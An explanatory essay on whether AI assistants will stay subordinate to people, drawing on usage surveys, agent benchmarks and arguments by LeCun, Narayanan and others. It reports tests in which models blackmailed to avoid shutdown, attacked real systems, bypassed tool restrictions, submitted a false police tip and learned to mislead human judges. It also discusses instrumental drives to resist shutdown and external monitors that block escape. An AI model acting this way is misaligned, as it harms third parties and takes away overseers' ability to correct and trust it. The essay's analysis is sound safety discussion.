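# Will AI assistants stay subordinate to people, and what keeps people intellectually capable?

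## AI assistants at work and at home, and what "subordinate" means

An AI assistant is a computer program that takes instructions in ordinary language and does mental work such as answering questions, drafting letters, writing software, or ordering groceries. The companies that sell these programs, and many researchers, expect them to remain helpers that people direct. For that to happen, the programs would have to stay under human direction as people give them longer jobs and watch them less, and people would have to keep enough knowledge and skill to direct them.

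### The machine as partner

The idea of the computer as a working partner is older than the personal computer. Its classic statement is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960). Licklider hoped that people and computers would work together as closely as the fig tree and a certain insect, which the tree needs to reproduce and which depends on the tree for food.

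He had a practical reason. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of what he called thinking was preparation for it: looking things up, converting other people's measurements to a common scale, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot graphs. This was a sample of one, and he hoped it was not typical. He wanted to give this preparatory work to the computer. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, judge the results and deal with the rare situations that no programmer had provided for.

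Licklider did not expect this division of labour to last for ever. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. The partnership was for the time in between, which might be 10 years, 15 or 500. He liked the arrangement in some large control systems of the 1950s much less, because their human operators were there "more to help than to be helped". Engineers had tried to automate these systems fully and fallen short, so the operators did whatever was left.

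Most households didn't have anything like a talking assistant until half a century later. Apple put Siri on its phones in 2011, and Amazon began selling a speaker with its own voice assistant, Alexa, in 2014. Companion chatbots such as Replika, which people use for conversation and comfort, came a few years later. In offices, assistants came to be called "copilots". GitHub gave that name in 2021 to a program that proposed the next lines of a programmer's code, and Microsoft later built copilots into its word processor and spreadsheet. Coding agents, which write, run and correct whole programs, followed. Household robots have developed more slowly. The most familiar one is still the robot vacuum cleaner, and 1X began taking orders for a humanoid housework robot only in October 2025.

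Licklider would have recognized much of the work that office workers give to AI. Among US employees who used AI at least once a year, 42% used it to consolidate information and 41% to generate ideas, according to Gallup survey data in HR Grapevine (2025). Generating ideas is closer to the work he had set aside for people.

### Who uses AI, and how much

About half of American employees use AI in their jobs, though most of them don't use it daily. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks the company's surveys of US workers, reports that in August 2026, 16% used AI daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology and 29% in finance, and ranged from 8% to 17% in seven other industries. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* shows that frequent use was more common among senior employees in the second quarter of 2026,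 at 51% of leaders, 36% of managers and 26% of employees who don't manage anyone.

Many US workers use generative AI, but for a small part of their working time. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a nationally representative survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work, up from 40.7% six months earlier. AI's estimated share of all working hours was 6.3%. The typical user therefore spends most of the working day without it, so any effect on their skills has had limited time to build up.

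Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent AI users report spending less time searching and writing, while most report no change in mental effort. Their own impression of effort doesn't show how well they would do the same tasks without AI.

All of these surveys cover only paid work, so they understate how far AI has entered daily life. They leave out the homework, recipes, health worries and late-night conversations that people bring to the same programs in their own time, as well as smart speakers and robot vacuum cleaners.

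### Assistants and agents

An assistant is an AI system that works on tasks a person sets and returns the result to that person. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. A traditional chatbot responds to what the user asks, whereas an agentic tool takes on a job of many steps that the user delegates, opening files, running commands and creating or changing documents by itself.

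The difference is one of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break agency down into seven capacities, each of which a system may have more or less of:

- representing its surroundings and its own state
- having goals
- attaching expected values to possible actions
- choosing among those actions
- planning and monitoring a sequence of them
- learning from results that differ from what it expected
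- doing all this without outside control

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up has several of these to a small degree, and Chai and Railton call it a low-order agent.

The same product can be an assistant or an agent, depending on the task. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built Codex for programmers, but about a fifth of its more than five million weekly users are now knowledge workers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). They mostly use it to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts. Codex is an assistant when an office manager gives it two versions of a contract, asks what changed, reads the answer and decides what to do. If the same manager gives it a folder of supplier contracts and tells it to prepare the renewals, it acts as an agent. It compares terms, drafts new versions and builds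 a table of costs, and the manager first sees the outcome when it is finished.

The same goes for a voice assistant in the kitchen. It reads out a list when someone asks what goes into pancakes, but it picks the brands, the shop and the delivery day when someone gives it a payment card and tells it to keep the kitchen stocked. An agent that hands its work back for approval is still an assistant by the definition above, but the person has made far fewer of the choices.

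People are moving quickly towards this second way of working. Johnston and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, which makes Codex, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who handed over at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point in the week.

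### How long a job an agent can finish alone

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this number measures task difficulty, though it is often misread as how long the agent runs. Agents usually work several times faster than people. The human times are those of newcomers to a project, such as freelance contractors, and someone who already knew the project would need less time.

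The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times for the new, longer tasks are estimates. METR also tried the models on work that no program can mark. It had them design new tests of AI for its researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

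Success rates in real jobs are much lower. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for research tasks inside the company. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring a model's training and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model.

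*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), measures this gap by comparing the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google observed. Naam is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but an independent trial points the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute sets for its employees.

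An agent in late 2026 can therefore finish a self-contained, week-long programming job and still need help with most day-long jobs at the company that built it. That need keeps people involved for now, but it is shrinking fast. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Three tests of "subordinate"

An AI is subordinate if it pursues goals that people set, and if people can in practice overrule it and do without it. A system can pass one of these three tests while failing another. Four familiar cases, one of them a human being, illustrate this.

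| | Does it pursue the goals of the people it serves? | Can they overrule it? | Can they do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane | Yes | Yes, at once | No, for heavy loads |
| Minister's chief of staff | Yes, if loyal | Yes, on whatever reaches the minister | Yes, after a costly handover |
| Autopilot | Yes | Yes, at the press of a button | Only if the crew can fly by hand |
| Home assistant that does the shopping | Perhaps only in part | Yes, if somebody reads the orders | Yes, with some trouble |

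Needing a machine starts to threaten control when something else is wrong too, for instance when the machine also serves somebody else's ends. Builders need a crane because nobody can lift a ten-tonne beam by hand. But the crane has no aims of its own, and it stops when the operator lets go of the levers. The builders' need for it troubles no one, because the crane cannot exploit that need and any other crane would do the job as well.

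A minister's chief of staff runs the diary, reads the papers first and decides which ones the minister sees. The minister sets the policy and can quickly dismiss the chief of staff, but can reverse only those decisions that come to light, and the chief of staff has some influence over which ones do. An AI that sorts a manager's mail and summarises reports is in much the same position. This is why the definition includes the words "in practice". People can also have a formal right to overrule a decision but be unable to use it because the decision is made too quickly. The passenger in a driverless car chooses the destination but can't overrule a swerve because, as Chai and Railton point out, the car has to make split-second decisions to avoid accidents, with no time to consult anyone.

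An autopilot holds the altitude and course that the crew select, and either pilot can disconnect it. Pilots who regularly fly by hand can do without it, but those who have not done so for years may be unable to. The disconnect button is then less useful, because they have to fly the aircraft themselves after pressing it.

A home assistant's subordination is weakest in the goals it serves. If a family tells it to buy good food cheaply, but the company that makes it earns a commission on certain brands, the assistant may follow every instruction and still choose some products to benefit the company. It therefore matters whom the assistant is subordinate to, since it can be subordinate to its maker without being subordinate to the household that uses it. The family can cancel any order, provided someone checks the orders. It can also go back to doing its own shopping, though this would take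 up some evenings.

The fig tree and the insect in Licklider's analogy cannot live without each other. A partnership like theirs would fail the test of whether people can do without the machine, however well the machine behaved. Licklider saw this close mutual need as the attraction, but anyone who wants AI to remain subordinate has reason to want AI to depend on people without people depending on AI.

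Today's most advanced agents are still fairly subordinate, judged by who sets their goals and who holds formal authority. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the agents' goals, but add that nothing in the nature of agency requires this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By the company's own account, its staff still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It is less clear how closely anyone can check the work. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that is presumably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but no researcher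 can have increased their reading fiftyfold, so more of what the agents do must now go unread.

The test with the least evidence is whether people could do without their AI assistants. Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, but heavy use alone does not show whether the staff could still work to an acceptable standard without it. They might just be slower or be unable to do the work.

Whether an assistant stays subordinate depends partly on human skill. To overrule a machine, a person has to notice that its answer is wrong and have some idea of a better one, and to do without it, they have to be able to do the job themselves. Both abilities may fade through deskilling, the decline of a skill for lack of practice. The same autopilot can therefore be subordinate to a skilled crew but not to one that has lost its skills. People can lose control even of an assistant that follows every order. Licklider's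 plan left people to judge the computer's work and to handle the rare cases it could not, and both duties require someone who still knows how to do the work that the computer has taken over.

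## The argument that AI will stay subordinate, premise by premise

People who forecast that AI will stay subordinate seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from the writings of its best-known defenders, it has four premises:

1. Intelligence does not bring a wish to rule.
2. Builders can make systems that pursue only the goals people set.
3. People will choose to keep the important decisions.
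4. Human judgment will keep adding value to what machines produce.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the main defender of the two claims about machines. The two claims about people come mainly from Arvind Narayanan, who studies AI at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor.

### Intelligence and the wish to rule

LeCun made his case in a social media post in 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports that he had no doubt AI would one day outdo people in every domain, but he expected people to stay in charge because ability is separate from the urge to dominate. The cleverest person in a company doesn't automatically become its boss. Evolution gave the urge to some social species, such as wolves and chimpanzees, but not to orangutans, which are clever but not social. An AI need not compete with people for the same resources, and nobody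 has to make survival its main goal. It could be like a brilliant member of a politician's staff who doesn't want the politician's job.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence produces ambition by itself, but the best-known people who worry about AI don't think that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is a more general form of LeCun's point. Bostrom and LeCun disagree about what happens when a very capable system pursues a goal, even a harmless one.

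The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described the problem in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win games. If it can plan well enough, it will work out that it can't win while it is off, that it plays better with more computing power, and that it would win less often if somebody gave it a different goal. The best plans for winning at chess therefore include staying on, getting more computers and protecting the goal from change. None of this requires ambition or a fear of death. Agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same few means, a pattern Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

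LeCun's comparison with staff is much weaker against this version of the worry. A chief of staff may well be loyal by nature, but also has a salary to lose, laws to obey and colleagues who would notice a plot. Some staff also end up in charge. Stalin's post as general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party was at first administrative, and he used its control over appointments to rise to power.

LeCun answered the objection in a public exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others in 2019. He argued that such trouble would require a designer foolish enough to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and that designers can add a restraint when they see bad behaviour. That works as long as the machine lets them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a machine would have reason to let them if it were unsure what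 people want and had grounds to trust their judgment.

For example, suppose a household agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the family wants it to sell the piano. Selling is worth +10 if they do and −10 if they don't. If the agent sells without asking, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it does nothing, it gets 0. If it asks first, and the family always knows what they want, it sells only when they want it to, so its expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore does best by asking first and accepting a refusal.

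Now suppose the family gives the wrong answer some fraction *e* of the time. Asking is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which drops below 2 once they are wrong more than 40% of the time. If the agent starts out 90% sure, selling at once is worth 8 and asking is worth 9 − 10*e*, so it has reason to stop asking once they are wrong more than 10% of the time. In this model, even an agent whose only goal is to give people what they want has less reason to defer to them as it becomes more confident and they become less competent, so keeping it correctable depends partly on human skill.

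Current systems don't calculate like this, but some have resisted replacement in tests. In 2025 Anthropic put its model Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where internal emails suggested that the model would soon be shut down. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, it turned to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of the scenarios, and other companies' models behaved similarly.

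Anthropic's later explanation gives LeCun some support. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and that it considers the problem fully removed from newer models. If so, the behaviour came from human writing rather than from intelligence itself. But nobody at Anthropic intended it. The company's alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, have since described other models that act against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker.

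### Whether builders can set the goals

LeCun's confidence rests on a design he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One part of the system predicts what would follow from each course of action. Another assigns a penalty to each predicted outcome, and the system takes the course with the lowest total. The builders fix some of those penalties permanently, so that learning cannot alter them. A kitchen robot might have a very high penalty for swinging its arm while holding a knife near someone.

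Today's assistants have no such part. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, then reward the kinds of answers and actions they prefer. The model's tendencies emerge from all of this training, and developers find out what they are by testing. LeCun has long criticised language models for being hard to control, so their misbehaviour is no evidence against his own design, though it is evidence about the assistants people actually use.

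Builders using his design would still have to write down objectives that capture what they mean, and even a precise objective can fail to do that. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that this would lead it to finish the race. The program instead found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, and it never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players did.

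The most serious recent evidence comes from security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorized access to real systems after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, then reported a similar problem with one of them, Mythos 5. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

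To test whether the model had taken everything for a game in the earlier incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. But Anthropic also found that the models never left the exercise to pursue their own projects, never hid evidence and never tried to work with other agents, and that they sometimes tried to stop the task. The company thinks such attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

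Milder versions have occurred in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

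The form that drew the most attention was a tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, filled it in as though it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them almost three months later. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

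None of these episodes looks like a bid for power, which counts in favour of LeCun's first claim. But they count against his second, because people who set a goal also set limits, mostly without stating them. Someone who asks for a document is not asking the system to break in to get it. The systems' persistence also resembles, in a mild form, what Omohundro predicted, since a restriction is one more obstacle between a system and its task.

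People disagree about how to describe the incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from a critic, Nathan Calvin, that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfigured test environment rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection gave the models the opportunity, and a model that followed its instructions would not have used it.

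Anthropic's defences now depend partly on controls outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. This is sensible engineering, but Anthropic would need it less if it were sure of its models' goals.

The broadest assessment of those goals is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues, among other things, that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment. It also lists ways this could be wrong. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from its earlier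 rating of very low.

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to training in good behaviour. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The review only weakly supports the claim that builders can set the goals, because it attributes present safety mainly to the models' limited ability, which developers are improving faster than anything else.

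### Whether people will keep the decisions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor base much less of their argument on the machine's goals. They count even major technologies as "normal", and compare AI to electricity and the industrial revolution. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly. They also argue that firms have their own reasons to control AI, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work.

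Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. The first factory owners to get electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had reorganised the whole factory around the assembly line, including how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganisation and thinks it has hardly begun.

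For the present, he puts the main obstacle to automation in reliability, which he separates from capability. An agent with 70% accuracy might do 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a firm can safely hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, and then someone has to check everything. Standard tests give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team therefore measured four other things:

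- whether an agent gets the same result each time
- whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings
- whether it can tell afterwards that it has failed
- whether its failures are recoverable

Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

He draws a rule of thumb from this: for now, an agent can have only two of three properties, which are being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person. An autopilot flies passengers automatically, but it can't do anything else. A general chatbot can help a lawyer with an important case if the lawyer checks its work, and it can sort holiday photographs unsupervised. If a firm tries to get all three properties at once, its agent may, for example, delete the production database.

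Narayanan also divides skilled work into deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering a result that someone can answer for. In software, executing means writing and debugging code, which was perhaps a third of the job before AI. Agents reduce that third, but not the work of finding out what the customer needs or of understanding the program well enough to take responsibility for it, and those parts may even grow. The engineer comes to resemble a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting.

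The comparison with a crane operator assumes that the operator can see the load. A beam that swings the wrong way is obvious from the cab, but a user will notice a bad clause in a machine-written contract only by reading it closely and knowing what it should contain. A crane can't get around a barrier on its own, as an AI agent might. One reader of the published talk observed that crane operators also have protective equipment, regular training, a licence and an insured employer. Much of their control comes from these arrangements, and few users of AI agents have any of them.

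The two-out-of-three rule also has a time limit, as Narayanan makes clear. Firms will keep people in charge out of self-interest as long as unreliable agents lose them money. If agents become as reliable as they are accurate, that incentive will disappear, and people will keep making the decisions only if they want to for some other reason.

The classic argument that AI assistants won't stay subordinate is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who suggested in 2012 that developers build "tool" AI and avoid "agent" AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents, for two reasons.

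There are two reasons to let an AI system act on its own instead of only advising people. The first is speed and cost. A system that has to wait for a person to approve each step is slower than one that acts, and in a field like stock trading the slower system loses. The second is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, run an experiment to settle a doubt, decide how long to think about a problem and learn from what happens, while a tool can use only what people give it. Anyone who owns a good tool will therefore always be tempted to let it act, and a competitor may do so first.

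Much of what has happened since fits this account, including the rapid move from coding assistants to coding agents. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces, Calvin cites the figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei called this ordinary business. He also defended Anthropic's general strategy by arguing that a company has far more influence over the rest of the industry if it is at the frontier. That may be right, but it also means that even a developer unusually worried about control feels it must keep up.

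The data on how people use AI are more mixed. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on samples of Claude conversations, distinguishes conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user and the model work on it together.

| Period and kind of use | Delegated | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, early 2025 | 43% | 57% |
| Chat, August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
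| Chat, November 2025 | 45% | 52% |
| Businesses' own software, August 2025 | 77% | Most of the rest |

People who chat with Claude have moved back and forth between collaborating and delegating, with no steady trend towards delegation. Businesses that build the model into their own programs delegate far more, partly because there is often nobody there to collaborate with it. The chat figures probably miss much of the recent shift towards delegation, because people now give their longest jobs to coding agents. The figures also don't measure the stakes, and one delegated decision about a loan matters more than a thousand delegated product descriptions.

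Narayanan answers the argument from competition by saying what should be prevented, not by predicting what will happen. He argues that a world in which AI hires and fires people would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government, whatever the AI's goals. He is responding to the many people who treat companies owned and run by AI as inevitable and hope that the AI will turn out to have good goals. Preventing such a world will take policy and politics, and he expects the work to be hard. He also points to occupations that survived forecasts of their end, such as radiology, where employment has grown since Geoffrey Hinton predicted its near-extinction a decade ago. Those employment figures show that people have kept their jobs, but they don't measure who makes the decisions in those jobs.

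### What human judgment still adds

If a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone, employers have a reason other than law or sentiment to keep the person. The best-known test of this is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. It pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a small but clear margin of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

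The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI helped when people were better than it at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% alone and the two together 69%. The people who could tell birds apart could also tell when to trust the AI, while the people judging reviews overruled it when it was right. Teams also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the results concerned creation.

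Most of these experiments used systems far weaker than today's, so their relevance to the future is in the pattern of their results. If people add value mainly where they judge better than the AI, they will add it in fewer places as AI improves, unless they are good at something the AI lacks. People's contribution shrank this way in chess. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary machines won a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Today a human partner adds almost nothing to the best chess programs.

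Newer medical studies with language models point in the same direction. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a trial with 1,298 members of the public. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people without them, partly because they left out symptoms or didn't take up a correct suggestion.

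Workplace studies often report more encouraging results, but many of them measure how much AI helps people rather than whether people improve on what AI does alone. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble and found that one person with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of a two-person team without it. The study had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much people added to what AI could do without them.

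Defenders of human judgment can still argue that people are more original than AI. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to great scientific discoveries in which someone sees a surprising connection between distant fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. He hypothesized that people improve their mental picture of a problem while they work on it, even overnight, and that current AI cannot, but he said this needed testing.

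The claim that AI is nowhere near great discoveries held up for only about three months, at least in mathematics. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a certain logic puzzle, 3-SAT, grows exponentially in the worst case. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed it or a stronger version of it, and they lost that support, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that a Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. In November AI proved a long-open conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, as Scott Aaronson, one of the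 two researchers it is named after, announced in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

Narayanan also argued in the keynote that AI advances fastest where a program can check the answer. This has held up better, and mathematics is the clearest case. He had classed creativity among the things nobody can check, but AI has turned out to show a good deal of it when given a checkable goal. People may still have an advantage where no proof or test settles the matter, such as in choosing which questions are worth the effort or judging whether a result is useful. The AI-designed tests that METR's researchers found useless fit this pattern. Narayanan expects human work to shift towards such judging and steering, and towards making what machines find understandable to people. Mathematicians have already begun doing the latter. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within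 days of the October refutation.

It is unclear whether people's advantage in judgment will last. AI is harder to train where people dispute the right answer, but nobody has shown that it can't learn to judge well. These disputes will also make it hard to tell when AI has caught up.

### What follows if a premise fails

The premises support one another, so the damage to the argument depends on which one is false. If capable machines do come to resist correction, whatever their builders intended, keeping them subordinate requires the builders to detect the resistance and train it out. Tests that a model can recognise are a poor way to detect it. If the builders fail too, people's desire to keep making the decisions won't help much, since the machine may work around them.

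Suppose instead that machines have no ambitions but often overstep their limits, which is roughly what the reports of 2026 describe. The result is accidents, which people can survive if they notice them and can undo them. Each accident does more harm the more access people have given the machine. The false police tip did little harm because it came from a small model with a web browser and a spam filter caught it.

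If people hand over the decisions, AI could pass every test of obedience and still stop being subordinate in practice, because nobody would be in a position to overrule it. Critics call the large-scale version of this gradual disempowerment. If human judgment stops improving results, the pressure to hand over decisions grows, because each human check then takes time and money and makes the outcome slightly worse. Of the four claims, the one about human value is the most visibly in doubt, and the willingness to keep people in charge has so far depended heavily on it.

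Many people who forecast that AI will stay subordinate also recommend that it should. LeCun wrote that "we will design" AI to be like the unambitious staff member, which is a plan as much as a prediction. Narayanan says that the future he describes is not guaranteed and that he wants to work towards it. Russell rejects the forecast but holds the recommendation all the more firmly, since he thinks that AI will escape control unless developers change how they build it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the method by which machines learn from reward, rejects the recommendation and has argued that people should accept AI as their eventual successor and prepare for it.

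Evidence that the forecast is shaky is therefore no reason to abandon the recommendation, but it changes what is needed to carry it out. Firms will keep a human check without being told to as long as it pays for itself. Once it doesn't, a firm that keeps the check will be competing with others that have dropped it, and probably only a rule that binds them all will preserve it.

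## How people can lose control of an assistant that obeys them

An assistant can carry out every instruction and still leave its user with little control. The user may approve work they can't judge. The assistant may influence what the user wants, and then obey wishes it helped to form. Or firms and governments may stop needing people's work, and then have less reason to care what people want, even if every machine obeys.

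### Approving work one cannot judge

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel told the classic story of a master who loses out to an obedient servant in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people fight because each wants the other to acknowledge him as free and independent. One gives in because he fears death, and becomes the other's servant. From then on the servant does the work, while the master gives orders and enjoys the results. But the master deals with the world only through the servant, and the acknowledgement he won is worth little to him because it comes from someone he doesn't respect. The servant sees his own skill in the things he makes, and gains a sense of independence that the master lacks.

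Such a master is like a landowner who hasn't farmed for twenty years. The servant suggests draining the lower field, but will do whatever the landowner decides. The landowner no longer knows what draining does to the soil, but agrees because the servant's advice has always been good. The servant has obeyed perfectly and has also, in effect, made the decision. The landowner could still say no, but can't tell when to, and couldn't run the farm alone.

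Much of Hegel's story doesn't carry over to AI. His servant wants acknowledgement and obeys out of fear, and the story depends on how work changes the servant's idea of himself. A user can end up like the landowner even if the AI has no such inner life. Hegel's servant also gains skill by working, whereas a language model mostly improves when its developer trains it. Much of the control that the user gives up therefore goes to the developer, who can change the AI or withdraw it. Hegel's story has no equivalent of the developer. And a user, unlike the landowner, can easily ask a second AI to check the first. This helps as long as the two make different mistakes and the user can tell which is right when they disagree.

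People can also approve work blindly when they have the knowledge to check it but not the time. In 2010, Americans learned that employees of large mortgage lenders had been signing sworn statements in foreclosure cases without checking the files. One employee testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month. More training would not have helped, because nobody can check a foreclosure file in a minute. OpenAI's researchers, however expert, may also lack the time to check their agents' output.

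Training can make matters worse by rewarding answers for looking right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied models trained with a common method that rewards the answers people prefer. They gave people a few minutes to check the models' work on reading questions and programming problems. People accepted wrong answers more often after the training, although the models had become no better at the tasks. The models had learned to produce what their judges would approve, which is a kind of obedience, without anyone telling them to mislead people.

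A person who only approves work also gets less practice at doing it, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in automated factories in 1983. The landowner could have judged the drainage plan in the first year, but he later lost the knowledge to do so for lack of practice.

### Influence over what people want

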